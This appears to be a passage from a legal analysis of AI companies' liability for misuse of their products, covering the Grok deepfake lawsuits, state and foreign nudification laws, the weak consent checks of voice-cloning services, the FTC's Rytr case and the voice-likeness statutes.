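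A third proposed class action, brought by a survivor of child abuse, accuses xAI of using Grok's abusive outputs to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the allegation is true, even a free user's request could be worth something to the company, though it would be difficult to put a price on one picture among billions. Megan Garcia similarly claimed that Character Technologies profited from her son's data.

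On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over the images. Virginia says the paywall "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Its attorney general, Jay Jones, also alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed the spicy setting to bring a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. The claim that xAI gave up safeguards to gain users is more useful as evidence than its wish for more users, which any company with a lagging product would share.

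SpaceXSI responded to the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits over Grok's sexual deepfakes by saying that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on its services. It said that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, the company had already told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

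Both states are suing under consumer protection law, accusing the companies of misleading the public about safeguards. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and the surrender of "ill-gotten gains". Those gains may differ from misuse revenue. If a mother subscribed because X said the images had stopped, her fee could be a gain from the deception even though she never misused the service. If a man subscribed to make such images, his fee would be misuse revenue even though the companies had not deceived him.

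### "The user made it"

xAI's main answer is that users generated the pictures and it did not. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that it has given this answer in three American cases. It made a similar point in London, where the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. In its written defence of 29 October, the company says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts." It removed some of the images, but argues that people would recognise the rest as fictitious, so they could not breach her privacy.

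Asato replies that the company's position is inconsistent. She says it has admitted that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If the model added details that nobody asked for, it is hard to call it a neutral tool that only followed instructions.

In July 2026 xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company accuses him of breaking its terms of service by using Grok to make child abuse images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, says xAI alleges that he designed his prompts to defeat its safeguards, and that it wants damages and a permanent ban.

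xAI's suit against Harwood is weak evidence that the company opposed the misuse all along. xAI gave up only one customer, and did so six months after victims began to sue. A company that had welcomed the income would have had the same reason to blame someone else. The case could also hurt xAI, because it may have to disclose how good its safeguards were in order to show that Harwood defeated them.

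xAI has also sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, after she sued it in New York over sexual images of her. It says that she broke its terms by not suing in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of her own case there (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

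These rulings concern where the cases will be heard and whether they should wait. By early December, no court was reported to have decided whether Section 230 protects xAI from these claims, or what anyone at the company intended. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the March class action as a possible test of Section 230. The teenagers have prepared for a Section 230 defense by alleging that the model itself creates each image and that the user controls nothing after typing the request.

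If a court reaches the question of intent, Grok's written instructions will probably matter more than its prices, as written instructions did in the Alien Chat case. In the instructions it published, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" do not necessarily mean a person is under age. Berger Montague adds that the instructions set no restrictions on adult sexual content by default. xAI also told Grok not to create child abuse material, but Berger Montague alleges that it gave no equivalent instruction about fake images of women. That omission would be significant evidence of intent if somebody at xAI had proposed such an instruction and been refused.

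### The whole product or one feature

The question in *Cox* was whether a service is tailored to misuse, and the answer can depend on whether a court examines the whole product or a single feature. The suits over Grok's sexual images mostly rest on other laws, but judges in those cases can face the same choice.

Suppose a general AI company earns $100 million a month. Customers who would cancel without its adult setting bring in $2 million of that. Among them, customers who use the setting on uploaded photographs of real people bring in $500,000, of which $450,000 is misuse revenue. (All these figures are invented.)

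| What the court examines | Monthly income | Misuse revenue | Share from misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole product | $100 million | $450,000 | 0.45% |
| The adult setting | $2 million | $450,000 | 22.5% |
| The adult setting applied to photographs of real people | $500,000 | $450,000 | 90% |

The company's conduct and revenue are the same in every row, but it looks like Sony selling video recorders in the first row and like a nudify site in the last. Even in the last row it has a defence, because the other 10% comes from people who used pictures of themselves or of a willing partner, and the test in *Sony* is what a product is capable of. A real nudify site has no such choice of rows, since the feature is its whole product.

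The argument for examining the whole product is that almost any product can look unlawful if a court isolates a narrow enough part of it. A Betamax's record button had few lawful uses if considered only when someone building a library pressed it during a copyrighted film. The opposing argument is that unless courts examine the feature itself, a company could protect any tool, however harmful, by attaching it to a popular chatbot. In *Nazemian*, the judge examined NVIDIA's download scripts rather than the platform around them.

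A workable rule would be to examine a feature separately if the provider treated it separately, by naming it, charging for it or switching it on and off. The spicy setting had its own name, and xAI allegedly advertised it as part of certain paid plans. That is enough to move the analysis from the first row to the second.

The third is harder to establish. One of the sites in Gibson and colleagues' study sold undressing as a separate tier, while xAI had no such tier. But in mid-January xAI announced a block on pictures of real people in revealing clothing in some places and not in others. Once it could block that use by location, it was also treating it separately. The weakness of this rule is that it penalises a company for building precise controls, so a court might reasonably apply it only to what the company did after it had them.

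### Laws that do not ask about intent

Under Minnesota's ban on nudification, in force since 1 August 2026, the state does not have to show that a company wanted the images or earned anything from them. It can seek $500,000 for each unlawful access or download, according to TechSpot.

xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. It calls the law a "clumsy attempt to prohibit nudification" and says that it could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear and satire. Its example is a picture of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers. The U.S. Justice Department has supported xAI's side, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

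Judge Donovan Frank has twice refused to block the law. In September he ruled that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. The state has asked him to dismiss the suit, according to MPR News.

The size of the penalty is a problem even for a company that tries hard to prevent abuse. Suppose the image service in the opening example installs a filter that stops 99% of its 40,000 abusive images a month, leaving 400. About 1.7% of Americans live in Minnesota, so if the customers are spread evenly across the country, around seven of those images would be made there. The company could owe $3.5 million for a month when its picture sales across all locations were $300,000. It might leave Minnesota, and xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users there. If xAI did so, its Minnesota cancellations would be another measure of how much revenue those features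 bring in.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, still requires knowledge but makes it easier to prove. The law is aimed partly at businesses that supply nudify sites, such as hosts and payment companies. A supplier is presumed to be knowingly helping a deepfake pornography service if it receives evidence that it is keeping the service running and doesn't stop within 30 days. AB 621 amended section 1708.86 of the state's Civil Code, which the attorney general cited in his cease and desist letter to xAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

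This presumption burdens far fewer honest companies than one based on profit, because few hosts keep serving a customer after receiving evidence about it. But someone may send mistaken or malicious notices about a lawful photo editor. A cautious host may then drop the editor rather than pay to investigate, since it earns little from any one customer.

The presumption works best against sites that only provide deepfake pornography. If someone sent X's payment company evidence about Grok, a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot with a "spicy" setting is a "deepfake pornography service", which again depends on whether the court considers the whole product or the one feature.

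Britain has targeted both the customers and the providers of these services. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government also announced in January that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to create such images. A tool's purpose is easy to prove for a nudify app, but harder for a general model, whose provider can say that it designed a picture editor.

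In May 2026, European negotiators agreed to add nudification to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, and to give companies until 2 December to comply. The ban covers systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Under the second part, a regulator would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, but would not need to examine xAI's subscription forecasts or decide what Musk meant about videotapes. Revenue may still matter, because a company that earns a lot from image generation can hardly say that it could not afford a filter.

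## AI voice services and revenue from cloned voices

When a fraudster uses a cloned voice to trick people out of money, the cloning service receives only the price of its software. Its revenue from misuse can therefore be tiny even when the fraud is large. This differs from a nudify site, which sells the abusive image itself.

### What a fraudster pays

Voice services usually charge for the amount of speech they generate, counted in characters, minutes or credits, and some require a cheap subscription for cloning. ElevenLabs, one of the largest, offers no cloning on its free plan. Its Starter plan includes instant cloning and 30,000 credits a month, and costs $1 for the first month and $6 a month after that, according to the company's *Flexible pricing for your needs*. At the March 2025 rates in its *API Pricing*, those credits would buy 30 minutes of high-quality speech.

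Speechify began with software for people with dyslexia and now advertises voice cloning from $19 a month. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company bills for a full year at once, which would be $228.

Suppose a fraudster clones a young man's voice from a video and uses it to tell the man's grandmother that he needs $5,000 for bail. If she pays, the fraudster has made $5,000 using a Starter plan that cost him $1 for the first month. The provider earns nothing extra, however much he steals.

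*ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's annual recurring revenue had reached $700 million by November 2026. If 10,000 fraudsters each kept a Starter plan for a year, they would pay $670,000, or about 0.1% of that. Large organisations supply 55% of the company's revenue (ElevenLabs, 2026), and excluding that revenue raises the fraudsters' share only to about 0.2%.

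A share this small is some evidence against purpose, because a company has little reason to want fraud that earns it almost nothing. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Direct Sales was convicted even though Dr Tate's morphine orders were a similarly small part of its income.

### The savings from not checking

A provider's gains from not checking that people agreed to have their voices cloned may be better evidence of complicity than its revenue from fraudsters. Skipping the check saves money and keeps honest customers who would have found it a nuisance.

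Suppose 100,000 people a month buy a $6 plan and 200 of them are fraudsters, who together pay $1,200. A check that the speaker has agreed would cost 50 cents a customer, or $50,000. It would also drive away 3% of the honest customers, who would have paid about $18,000. Skipping the check is then worth $68,000 to the company, more than 50 times its misuse revenue. (All these figures are invented.)

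That saving explains why a company might leave out the check, but not why it would want fraud. It would save nearly the same amount if it had no fraudulent customers, so its plan does not depend on them, which under Duff's test suggests that it does not intend the fraud. The figures are more useful for proving recklessness or negligence. If each of the 200 fraudsters takes $5,000 from one victim, the victims lose $1 million, and the check would be worth its cost if it prevented 7% of that loss. A manager who saw those numbers and refused the check would have consciously disregarded a serious risk.

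### What the testers found

In March 2025 the consumer group Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies did not take basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. NBC Miami described the checks and prices:

| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Price of a custom clone |
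|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A box to tick | $5 |
| Speechify | A box to tick | Free |
| PlayHT | A box to tick | Free |
| Lovo | A box to tick | Free |
| Resemble AI | A live recording, which testers faked by playing audio from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | A recording of a specific consent statement | Free |

Descript had the strongest consent check and didn't charge for cloning, which makes it harder for the other companies to argue that they couldn't afford such a check. Someone could still get past it by using another service to fake the consent statement.

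Claburn reported in The Register that several of the companies defended their practices to Consumer Reports. ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. It also said it was adding signed data to its audio files to record their origin. These measures would do little to protect the grandmother, because her grandson isn't a public figure, a telephone call carries the sound but not the data attached to the file, and the testers got their clone by ticking a box. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions.

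The test measured how easily a researcher could clone a voice, so it doesn't show how often criminals do it. As NBC Miami noted, there is little research on how many telephone scams use AI, and scammers were already posing as grandchildren in trouble before the technology existed.

A newer test covers only Speechify. In July 2026, Consumer Federation of America (2026), working with law students at UCLA, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate the company. By then Speechify asked users to read a script aloud before cloning a voice, but it accepted recordings that did not match the script and let users skip the reading by uploading a file. Speechify gave no warning when the testers had its voices read out a demand for unpaid tax, a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for $5,000 bail. It also gave none when they cloned Joe Biden's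 voice from a speech and had it repeat the message of a fake 2024 robocall that told Democrats not to vote.

This evidence comes from the advocacy group that filed the complaint, but anyone with a subscription could repeat the test. Speechify's terms of service forbid deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent. The group argues that better checks would be cheap, but for the cost of identity checks it cites a price guide from a company that sells them, so Descript's example is more persuasive.

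A script check that accepts any words is odd, because it inconveniences honest customers as much as a real check would but stops nobody. Speechify may have meant the script only to produce a good voice sample, in which case the check is not evidence of bad faith. If the company meant it to establish consent, and somebody there knew that it did not work, the check would be evidence of knowledge.

### Supplying the means of deception

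Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company can violate it by giving others the means to deceive. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traces the theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing maker that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops that bought the goods knew the truth, but the Court still held Winsted responsible because it had given them the means to deceive their own customers.

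The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists at least three situations in which the theory may apply: (1) a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, (2) it sells an inherently deceptive product, which for the FTC includes punch boards made for illegal lotteries, or (3) it sells an ordinary product while knowing, or having reason to know, that the buyer will use it to deceive. None of these requires the supplier to want the deception, and the supplier's income is not an element of any of them. Revenue would mostly matter as evidence of what the supplier of an ordinary product knew.

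### The Rytr case

In September 2024 the FTC applied the theory to Rytr, which sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools. One of them wrote customer reviews from a product name and a few keywords. According to the complaint, the tool added specific details the user had not supplied, so a review would almost certainly be false if the user posted it. The FTC claimed that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and an order that December banned it from offering any review-writing service.

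The two Republican commissioners dissented. Ferguson argued that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review, and that the FTC's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, paper and word processors. He accepted that the FTC can act against the supplier of a tool with lawful uses, but only if the supplier knew or had reason to know what the buyer would do with it. The complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr had generated.

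In the other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued that Rytr's pricing undercut the FTC's claim that the company intended its tool to produce unlimited reviews. Rytr charged $9 a month for up to 100,000 characters and $29 for unlimited writing of every kind, so customers couldn't buy reviews alone. A separate price for reviews would have given the FTC evidence that the bundle doesn't. But the bundle is weak evidence of innocence, because a company that hoped to attract writers of fake reviews could also have sold them a bundle.

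The FTC had better evidence in Rytr's usage records, which showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. Even on the unlimited plan, those 24 would have paid a total of only $696 a month. Holyoak objected that the complaint did not specify exactly how long the drafts had taken, but according to Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands, including in a single month. Ten thousand in a month is more than 300 a day, which, like Tate's orders for morphine, far exceeds any ordinary customer's lawful need.

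The flat fee weakens this comparison. Tate paid for every tablet, so he presumably meant to use or sell them all. Rytr's unlimited plan charged nothing for extra drafts, and the tool offered up to three versions at a time, so a subscriber might have thrown most of the drafts away. If Rytr had charged 30 cents a review, a customer who spent $3,000 on 10,000 of them would have been much harder to explain.

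On 22 December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside. It held that the tool had legitimate uses, that the heavy users' records did not show that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone was using the reviews to deceive the public, and that the order burdened innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the agency's first under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required it to review its past orders. Because Rytr settled and then agreed to the reversal, no court ruled on the dispute.

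### After Rytr

Voice cloning also has lawful uses, such as narrating audiobooks and giving speech to people who cannot talk. Under the FTC's present view, a case against a cloning service would probably have to show what the service knew about its customers. The service's records could help show this, because an author might use one cloned voice for hours but probably wouldn't clone 40 voices and generate a request for bail money in each.

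The complaint against Speechify mostly argues that the company's weak checks are unfair and mislead the public. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The cost of a consent check matters directly when weighing injury against benefits, but the revenue from fraudsters' subscriptions hardly matters. In the Rytr case, the FTC faulted its own earlier complaint for showing no injury. Victims of voice-cloning fraud can show the money they lost, but someone still has to trace the cloned voice to a particular service.

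In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, Consumer Reports also says it has asked the FTC to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. As proposed in 2024, the rule would cover suppliers that knew or had reason to know that customers would use their goods or services for impersonation.

### Purpose, commercial use and marketing

Some laws base liability on the tool itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue the supplier of a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. The proposed NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would cover a product that meets any one of three tests.

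| Test | Where it appears | Revenue fact that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of people | ELVIS Act and, in similar words, the NO FAKES bill | The share of income that comes from unauthorised copies |
| The tool has only limited commercially significant use apart from such copies | NO FAKES bill | The amount of income from lawful uses |
| The supplier markets the tool for making such copies | NO FAKES bill | Sales that the advertisements brought in |

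A general voice service should do well on the first two tests. ElevenLabs could point to its sales to insurers and telephone companies. The wording about commercially significant use resembles the tailored-service test in *Cox*. An app that sold only the voices of singers who had not consented would fail both, even if it earned little.

The marketing test can apply to a company that earns less than 1% of its revenue from misuse. According to Claburn, PlayHT and Speechify both suggested using their voices for pranks. Speechify also allegedly told customers on its website that they could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and invited them to sample the voice of a loved one. Alongside a suggestion to prank friends by pretending to be someone else, "anyone's" reads more like an invitation to copy people's voices without their consent than a claim that the software works on every kind of voice.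 Sales figures would add to this evidence if they showed that the prank pages brought in subscribers and that the marketing staff kept the pages for that reason.

The Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify has broken the ELVIS Act. The allegation will be hard to prove if a court considers the whole company, which offers more than 1,000 voices for reading text aloud. It would be easier to prove if the court examined only the cloning feature, as the judge did with NVIDIA's scripts, but many customers may be using that feature to clone their own voices, which would weaken the claim.

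### Voices that the provider sells itself

A provider can also clone a voice and sell it itself. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, allege that Lovo obtained recordings from them through the freelance site Fiverr by misstating what the recordings were for, then sold clones of their voices to subscribers under invented names. Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims but allowed others to proceed, including those under the state's consumer protection law and its law against using a person's voice without consent.

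New York's voice law covers uses for advertising or trade, so Lovo's income helps establish an element of the claim. The alleged wrong is Lovo's own, so nobody has to use that income to infer what Lovo wanted its customers to do. Two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, brought a similar case against ElevenLabs in 2024, alleging that the company had used their recordings to build stock voices that it offered to every customer. The parties later settled.

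The same company can face both kinds of claim. If a Speechify customer uploads a recording of his neighbour, the customer has chosen the victim, and the company's responsibility depends on what it knew or encouraged. Speechify also allegedly offered subscribers a ready-made voice called "Mr. President", which its blog promoted as a Barack Obama simulator. The Consumer Federation of America found no sign that Obama had agreed to this. If he had not, a claim over that voice would resemble the one against Lovo.

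Income from a stock voice is hard to separate from the rest of a subscription. Dividing Speechify's $29 Premium fee equally among 1,000 voices gives each about 3 cents a month, which surely undervalues a former president's voice and overvalues one that nobody uses. Records of how often subscribers chose each voice would allow a fairer division.
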